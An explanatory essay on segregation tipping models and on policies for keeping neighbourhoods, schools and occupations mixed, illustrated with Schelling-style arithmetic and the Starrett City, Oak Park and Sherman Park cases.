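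Even where schools can tip, tipping may not be the cause of their segregation. From 2002 to 2018, the fraction of American public schools with a segregated minority intake roughly doubled, while the fraction with a segregated white intake fell even faster. According to Caetano and Maheshri, in *Explaining Recent Trends in US School Segregation*, Hispanic immigration was the biggest cause of both trends, ahead of parents choosing schools by their ethnic mix. If a city's children are 70% Hispanic, most of its schools will have few white pupils however tolerant everybody is.

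### Occupations and workplaces

In principle, researchers could also apply the break search to occupations by looking for the share of women above which growth in the number of men drops sharply.

Such a drop could have several explanations. If it came while men were still the majority, a dislike of being outnumbered could not explain it alone. Men may expect an occupation with many women to lose pay or prestige. An occupation can also change for reasons unrelated to its mix of men and women. If a new machine makes the work more routine and cheaper, men with better offers may stop entering while women with worse offers start, even if neither group minds the other. Occupations also grow and shrink, as suburbs do, so the objection that Davis and colleagues raised applies to a gap in head counts, and a gap in shares would be better evidence.

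Segregation can also change as workplaces open and close, and a search for tipping in existing workplaces would miss this. Suppose a town has ten workplaces, each with an even mix of two groups. If five close and five others open that each employ only one group, the groups are more segregated, although no workplace has changed its mix.

### Other causes of the same pattern

**Organised discrimination** can produce a very low threshold without any change in white attitudes. Until the Fair Housing Act of 1968, many American sellers and landlords could legally turn Black families away, which concentrated their demand in the few places open to them. In the example of 100 homes, suppose that exclusion elsewhere raises the highest minority offers from $1,200 to $1,250. There is then no stable equilibrium near the 20% mix, and the neighbourhood tips. The near-zero thresholds of 1940 and 1950 may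 therefore reflect how few neighbourhoods were open to Black families as well as how intolerant white residents were.

**Income** could separate groups who don't mind each other, if one group can't afford the other's neighbourhoods. Davis and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because the incomes of white and minority households overlap a good deal. If income explained segregation, households with similar incomes would live together across racial lines far more often than they do. Income does seem to shift the tipping threshold, though. Card and colleagues found lower thresholds in cities where white residents were richer and higher ones where Black and Hispanic residents were richer. The two effects were similar in size, so a rise in everybody's income would leave the threshold roughly unchanged.

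In *Beyond Racial Attitudes*, Blair (2023) studies **outside options**, the other places a family could live. He uses "tipping point" in a third sense, to mean the minority share at which white households leave at the highest rate. He imagines a city with one all-white tract and one all-minority tract. If minority families move into the white tract, white families who strongly prefer white neighbours will stay, because the only alternative is the all-minority tract, which they like even less. A strong dislike of the other group can therefore go with a high tipping point.

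He calculates the tipping point by dividing a margin, which is how much white residents would have to lose before they left in the greatest numbers, by a sensitivity, which is how much each extra minority neighbour matters to them. He then adds the result to the present minority share. In a tract that is 20% minority, a margin of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2 give a tipping point of 0.20 + 0.5/2 = 45%. The tipping point is the same if white residents mind twice as much but would also lose twice as much by moving.

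Blair's estimate of the average tipping point across 38,000 tracts rose from 15% in 1970 to about 41% in 2010. A difference of one standard deviation in white residents' preferences went with a 7-point difference in a metropolitan area's tipping point in 1970, but with no measurable difference by 2010. His measure of outside options, the concentration of minority residents in particular tracts, hardly mattered in 1970 but went with a 14-point difference by 2010. However, Blair infers preferences, options and tipping points from the same census counts, and his "preference" measure also includes anything that tends to go with a tract's minority share, such as its schools.

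**Moves for ordinary reasons** are the easiest cause to overlook. Suppose a tract has 4,000 people, 90% of them white. Over ten years, half of each group moves away for a new job, a bigger flat or a divorce, so 1,800 white and 200 minority residents leave. If 90% of the people who replace them are white, the mix stays the same. If only 60% are, 1,200 white people move in, which leaves the tract 75% white with 600 fewer white residents, a loss equal to 15% of its starting population. That is more than the average gap that Card and colleagues found, and it came entirely from people choosing not to move in, not from anyone leaving because of the mix. This is a likely path, because white respondents in Detroit were much less willing to move into a mixed neighbourhood than to stay in one.

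White families also left cities for reasons that had little to do with their own street. Even families on all-white blocks could avoid a city's taxes or schools by moving to a suburb. Blair quotes an estimate by Leah Boustan that each Black migrant who arrived in a northern city led 2.7 white residents to leave for the suburbs. White residents can leave a city because of arrivals miles away, so a tract's own racial mix may not predict their departure.

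### Inferring preferences from a break

A break that is real, in the right place and free of the suburban problem shows that white population growth depends steeply on the mix near that point. It does not measure the typical resident's tolerance, which can be far from the mix at which a place tips.

The break could also result from fears about house prices, beliefs about schools or estate agents steering customers elsewhere, rather than from a dislike of neighbours. The link Card and colleagues found with survey attitudes makes dislike more plausible as part of the explanation, but it is a correlation across 81 cities, and Blair's figures suggest that it has weakened.

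People may all care a great deal about the mix of their neighbourhood even when there is no break in the data. If their limits vary widely, so that few are nearly indifferent between staying and leaving at any one mix, white population growth falls gradually as the minority share rises. Boundaries also blur a break, since a tract that covers half of one neighbourhood and half of another has an average mix that no resident experiences.

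Better evidence on preferences comes from individual households. In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues compared homeowners who got a new neighbour of a different race right next door with homeowners who got one slightly further along the same block. Both groups live in the same tract, with the same schools, taxes and estate agents, and nearly the same prospects for house prices. Black and white owners alike were more likely to move when the new neighbour was next door. The difference isolates a reaction to the neighbour's race, but it doesn't show whether a street will tip, because that depends on whether each departure prompts, on average, at least one more.

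## Keeping a mixed outcome in place

If no mixed equilibrium is stable, any measure that maintains the mix has to stay in force for as long as people want the mix. A single push may be enough when a stable mix exists but the place has settled at a different equilibrium.

### Capping one group

The neighbourhood with 100 As, 50 Bs and tolerances running evenly from 0 to 5 has no stable mix, because As keep arriving until the Bs no longer accept the ratio. Schelling showed that limiting the number of As can solve this. If only 40 As may live there, 40 Bs are content to live with them, and the neighbourhood settles at 40 of each. Those As would accept up to 120 Bs, so none of them wants to leave.

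The cap removes one of the two responses that make a mix unstable. When a few Bs leave, the place becomes more attractive to As, but no more As can come in. That leaves only the Bs' response, which is weak at this mix. If the number of As per B rises by 1%, the number of Bs willing to stay falls by only 0.25%.

| Limit on As | Bs who stay | As' share of the place | Bs needed to keep the rest from leaving |
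|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46 | 30% | about 4 |
| 40 | 40 | 50% | 10 |
| 50 | 36 | 58% | about 14 |
| 60 | 30 | 67% | 20 |
| 62 | 27 | 69% | about 23 |
| 63 or more | none | 100% | – |

A cap of 62 works in theory, but the mix would collapse if five Bs happened to leave at once. With a very low cap, the As would leave instead. If the limit were ten As, about 48 Bs would come in, which is more than the ten As would accept.

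In Schelling's less tolerant example, with 100 As, 50 Bs and tolerances up to 2, he limited both groups. By the same arithmetic, a limit on As alone can also work, but only if it is between 22 and 25. Limits on both groups can hold any mix that everybody inside accepts. For example, if the place admits 20 of each group, the As inside would accept up to 32 Bs and the Bs up to 24 As. Another 30 As and five Bs would like to join them but can't. If the highest tolerances in the two groups multiply to less than one, no mix is acceptable to everybody inside, and limits can't help.

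### Capping the ratio or the total

A landlord might prefer to limit the ratio of As to Bs. In the more tolerant example, if no A may enter once there are two As for every B, the place settles at 60 As and 30 Bs, just as it would with a cap of 60.

A limit of three As per B allows 60 As and 20 Bs, but this mix doesn't last. If one B leaves, there are 3.16 As per B, and only 18 of the remaining 19 Bs accept that. The limit keeps new As out but doesn't make any of the 60 leave, so the ratio rises with each departure until no Bs remain. Schelling describes this outcome, in which only one group is left but some of its members are kept out. In this example, a ratio limit holds a mix only if the limit is below 2.5 As per B.

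Limiting only the total number of residents is weaker still. Suppose that the less tolerant place admits at most 40 people in total, from either group. Everybody is content with any mix from 15 As and 25 Bs to 22 As and 18 Bs, and nothing pushes the mix back towards the middle. Schelling points out that ordinary turnover can carry the mix outside this range, and then the smaller group leaves. The mix is more likely to drift towards As, because at 20 and 20 there are six times as many As as Bs waiting to get in.

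Dokumacı and Sandholm reached a similar result with taxes. They wanted to keep the neighbourhood of 100 As and 50 Bs, with tolerances up to 5, below 80 residents. They measured the tax in units of tolerance, so a resident with a tolerance of 3 who pays a tax of 1 stays only if the ratio is below 2. When everyone paid the same tax, rising from 0 to 2 as the population grew from 70 to 80, the population stayed at about 76, but the mix kept changing slowly until nearly all the residents were As.

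When the Bs' tax started only at 80 residents, the place settled at 40 As and 40 Bs. At that mix the As pay a tax of 2, so only the 40 As with tolerances of at least 3 stay, and the tax has the same effect as Schelling's cap. A smaller difference between the two groups' taxes also worked. When the Bs' tax rose a tenth as fast as the As', the result was about 44 As and 36 Bs. Both successful taxes charge As and Bs different amounts.

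### Making people more or less tolerant

Whether campaigns for tolerance help depends on who changes. In Dokumacı and Sandholm's earlier example with 50 Bs and 100 As whose tolerances are all between 3 and 5, no mix is stable. If 30 As become intolerant, accepting at most half a B per A, there is still no stable mix, because the other 70 want to come in and the Bs never accept more than 62.5 As. A stable mix appears only when more than 40 As have become intolerant. With 60 intolerant As, it is the mix of 40 and 40 from the section on stability.

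Conversely, if a campaign made those 60 As as tolerant as the others, they would move into the neighbourhood and their arrival would drive out the Bs.

Schelling concluded that the smaller group generally has to be the more tolerant one. If As outnumber Bs by five to one, an evenly mixed place can last only if at least four fifths of the As can't accept equal numbers. In Dokumacı and Sandholm's example, a campaign among the Bs would work better. If their highest tolerance rose from 5 to 9, a stable mix of all 100 As and 33 Bs would be possible, but the people who are already outnumbered would have to do the adjusting.

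### Arriving together

Concerted entry changes the starting point, not people's preferences. In the example with 100 people in each group, at least 27 Bs had to enter an all-A place together to reach the mix of 80 and 80. The neighbourhood of 100 As and 50 Bs has no stable mix to reach, so even all 50 Bs arriving together would not be enough. If a cap keeps the number of As at 40, slightly more than ten Bs are enough, so a cap and concerted entry can work together.

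Institutions with a fixed intake also have to change their mix through new members. Schelling noted that a college that suddenly wants 10% of its students to be Black has to make 40% of its first-year students Black, and can then admit no more for three years. The other three year groups would have no Black students. Admitting 10% each year avoids this, but Black students would make up only 2.5% of the college in the first year. Which plan leaves them less isolated depends on whether they compare themselves with their year or with the whole college.

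A temporary quota can have the same effect in an occupation. In the two-sector model of Chen, Dong and colleagues, one stable outcome has no women in a sector that 60% of women would choose if only pay mattered. The unstable equilibrium next to it has 10% of women and 60% of men in that sector. If reserved places kept more than 10% of women there long enough for the men to adjust, other women would follow, and the quota could end. With a smaller quota, the women would leave once it ended. Measuring women's share only while a quota is in force can't distinguish these two cases.

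Planners can instead spread newcomers thinly, so that no neighbourhood gets close to its tipping point. Federal courts ordered Yonkers, just north of New York City, to build 1,000 low- and middle-income flats in largely white areas. According to City Limits, the plan used small, scattered buildings to try to avoid the backlash that had crippled integration plans elsewhere, but the city and white residents opposed it. Scattering also leaves each family heavily outnumbered, and in the 1976 Detroit survey more than half of Black respondents said they would not be the only Black family in a neighbourhood.

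Davis and colleagues warn that other residents' moves may partly or wholly undo such policies. They found the most drastic changes at the edges of racial clusters, so new homes there are probably riskier than the same number further away.

### Improving one of the options

Lynham and Neary used their game of two websites to compare ways of bringing separated groups together. In their example, with 17 As and 13 Bs, the As end up with the better site to themselves in the long run. A planner who wants everybody on that site can improve it or reduce users' dislike of the other group. By their formula, the value of each fellow group member on the better site would have to rise by about 20% for both groups, or the dislike would have to fall by about 29%. They proved that if a given percentage cut in dislike is enough, improving the better site by the same percentage is too.

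This result depends heavily on the form of the payoffs. The values of a fellow group member on the two sites always add up to 1, so improving the better site makes the other one worse. After the 20% improvement, each fellow B is worth 1.14 points on the better site and −0.14 on the other. If the worse site stayed as it was, the better site would have to improve by about 40%, and reducing dislike would then take a smaller percentage change than improving the site.

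Their other policy result is that improving the worse site never brings everybody together there. If everybody uses the same site, they face the same number of disliked users on either one, but their own group's company is worth less on the worse site, so both groups do better sharing the better one. Improving the worse site also makes it a more attractive place for a group to move to on its own. If it becomes the better site, the groups may separate again with the sites swapped.

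Lynham and Neary ignore costs and assume that everybody agrees which site is better, that payoffs rise in proportion to head counts, and that the sites have unlimited room. A physical neighbourhood has a limited number of homes, so improving it raises rents, which one group may not be able to afford. But Lynham and Neary also cite work in which revitalising a poor neighbourhood can bring beneficial integration.

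When people care about own-group share and also have their own tastes, the most useful improvement gives them strong and differing reasons to choose an option. Suppose that tastes are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and that an option with only one's own group is worth 1.2 points more than an option with none of it. For equal groups, *k* is 1.2, so the even mix is unstable. If the options become more distinctive and tastes spread out to between −1.5 and 1.5, fewer people are nearly indifferent, *k* falls to 0.8 and the even mix becomes stable. A school could make itself more distinctive by specialising in music, provided that music appeals equally to both groups.

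### Weighing the effect on others

In the earlier example of two full blocks of 100 homes, the groups separated because movers ignored their effect on their neighbours. Suppose both blocks are evenly mixed, so everybody gets 10 points. If an A from one block swaps with a B from the other, each loses 0.08 points, while the other 198 residents lose about 27.6 points in total.

Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009), in *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, calculated what happens if people give some weight to these losses. A mover counts the change in their own payoff in full, plus the change in everybody else's multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. A weight far below 1 was enough to keep the mixed outcome in place, although economists would expect a weight of 1 to be necessary, which is equivalent to a tax equal to the harm that each move does to others.

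In the two-block example, the long-run state is the one with the highest value of

weight × total payoff + (1 − weight) × potential

Total payoff is 2,000 when the blocks are mixed and 1,200 when the groups live apart, while the potential is 1,000 when they are mixed and 1,300 when they live apart. The mixed state wins if the weight on total payoff, with the rest on the potential, is more than 3/11, or about 27%.

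Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues analysed a city with many blocks and one kind of resident, who likes a half-full block best. If a full block is worth nothing, the weight has to be at least a third. The required weight rises as people like a full block more, reaching one half when a full block is worth half as much as the ideal one. When a full block is worth more than two thirds of the ideal, a very small weight has no effect. Simulations with two groups showed the same change from separation to mixing. In their other study of city blocks, Grauwin and colleagues found that a low tax can greatly reduce segregation in some circumstances.

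A few unselfish people may be enough to keep a mixed outcome in place. Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018), in *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, added altruists who move only when the total payoff of the whole city rises. Without them, selfish residents settle in blocks about 71% full and get about 0.59 points each, out of a possible 1. The altruists leave these blocks and gather in an emptier one. Once enough of them live there, selfish residents move in from the crowded blocks. When the block is half full, the altruists leave for another, and the process repeats until no block is more than half full.

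The number of altruists needed is half the capacity of one block, however large the city is. With 36 blocks of 225 homes and 3,240 residents, that is about 113 people, or 3.5% of residents. In a city ten times as large, the same 113 people would be 0.35%.

These residents care about crowding and don't belong to different groups, so the result doesn't carry over directly to a mix of two groups. Jensen and colleagues also warn against applying it to real towns, where people anticipate what others will do and disagree about what the best outcome is. The result also depends on how blocks connect. Su, Xiong and Zhang (2020) linked the blocks in a star pattern in *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks*. Selfish residents then reached the best state without altruists, and adding altruists gradually lowered the average payoff.

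### The quota at Starrett City

Starrett City, a complex of 46 towers in Brooklyn with 5,881 subsidised flats, opened in the 1970s. Many people had feared that it would attract only Black and Hispanic tenants, and New York City had approved the plan after the developer promised a racially mixed community. The managers aimed to let 64% of the flats to white tenants, 22% to Black tenants and 8% to Hispanic tenants. When a flat became vacant, they offered it to an applicant of the same race or national origin as the departing tenant. These details come from *United States v. Starrett City Associates* (1988), the ruling by the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, that ended the practice.

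In the model's terms, this capped each group separately, and the shares hardly changed from 1975 until the ruling. That is weak evidence about preferences, because replacing each departing tenant with someone from the same group keeps the mix constant as long as enough people from each group apply.

The managers argued that white tenants would leave without the quota. Their experts disagreed on the tipping point. One reported estimates from 1% to 60% minority, with a consensus between 10% and 20%, while another put it at about 40% Black for this complex. Because minority families were larger, minority residents consistently made up about 45% of the population, far above the consensus range, though the quota was in force the whole time.

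The mix could also have changed without anybody fleeing. In October 1985 only 22% of the people on the waiting list were white. If a tenth of the flats had changed hands each year and the managers had let them in proportion to that list, the share of flats with white tenants would have fallen from 65% to 47% in five years and to 37% in ten.

### Arguments over quotas

Qualified Black applicants waited an average of 20 months for a two-bedroom flat, compared with two months for white applicants. The federal government sued under the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which forbids landlords to refuse or delay housing because of race. The Second Circuit ruled two to one that the Act did not allow "rigid racial quotas of indefinite duration" that restrict minority applicants' access. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Justices Void Apartment Bans if Segregation Results*, the Supreme Court declined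 to hear the case.

The majority distinguished quotas that reserve places for an under-represented group from quotas that cap a group's numbers. American courts had generally upheld the first kind, mostly in employment cases, but considered the second doubtful because the burden falls on the people the law is meant to help. In Schelling's model, people kept out by a cap have somewhere else to live, so the cap doesn't harm them. Many Black families lacked that alternative, which is why Congress passed the Act.

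Judge Jon Newman dissented, arguing that the Act's purpose was to end segregation and that Congress never intended to forbid a landlord to maintain integration. Nobody was permanently refused a flat, and white pensioners sometimes waited longer than Black ones. Several nearby complexes without such a policy had become segregated, including one across the street. This suggests that the policy helped prevent segregation, but the complexes may have differed in other ways.

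The majority also objected that the quota had no end. It had run for ten years, and the managers expected to need it for at least fifteen more. The models partly support this objection. If no mix is stable without the cap, the cap has to be permanent. But if tipping is one-sided and a range of mixes can last, the managers could have lifted the cap once the complex was safely inside that range. Newman wanted a trial where the managers could show they still needed the policy.

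Another objection is moral, because a ceiling makes Black families wait so that white families who dislike having many Black neighbours will stay. The majority held that the threat of white flight could not justify this. On the other side, the psychologist and civil rights advocate Kenneth Clark told the court that destroying one of the country's model integrated communities would be a tragedy. Newman thought both positions had substantial arguments behind them and that the choice should remain with property owners until Congress decided otherwise.

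City Journal's *Subsidizing Discrimination at Starrett City* argues that the housing subsidies can strengthen the incentive to discriminate. Cheap flats do create long queues, and a landlord with a long queue can turn applicants away without losing rent.

### Persuasion in Oak Park

Oak Park, a suburb on Chicago's western edge, tried to influence moves without limiting anybody's access. WBEZ's *Not in Your Front Yard* (2018) describes how estate agents in nearby parts of Chicago hired Black actors to walk down white streets, put up many for-sale signs, bought houses cheaply from frightened owners and sold them to Black families at a profit. Oak Park banned for-sale signs. Such a ban affects people's expectations, not their tolerance, so it can help only where people would sell because they expect their neighbours to.

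The village also passed a fair housing ordinance in 1968. When lenders began to avoid the area, one savings institution, whose president lived there, continued to lend. The Oak Park Regional Housing Center then advised people looking for a home and encouraged them to consider buildings where their own race was under-represented. It reports that 65% to 80% of the moves it assists are to such buildings, compared with fewer than 20% of moves typically.

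The American Prospect (2011) reports a smaller difference, using a looser measure that also counts moves that only sustain integration. On this measure, 82% of moves made with the centre's advice counted, compared with 49% of other moves. Neither comparison is an experiment, and people who ask such a centre for help may already be more open to mixed buildings. The village also required landlords who received its financial aid to use the centre for referrals. By 2011 the centre had lost some influence, as owners converted rented flats to condominiums and tenants searched online.

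Residents' commitment to integration was not enough to keep Sherman Park in Milwaukee mixed. Yinger, in *The Impact of Housing Discrimination on Housing Quality*, reports that the neighbourhood had an active residents' organisation devoted to integration. Sherman Park was less than 1% Black in 1970 and about a quarter Black in 1980, when integration there seemed to be a success. By 1990 almost half of its residents were Black, and its white population had fallen by more than 60% since 1970.
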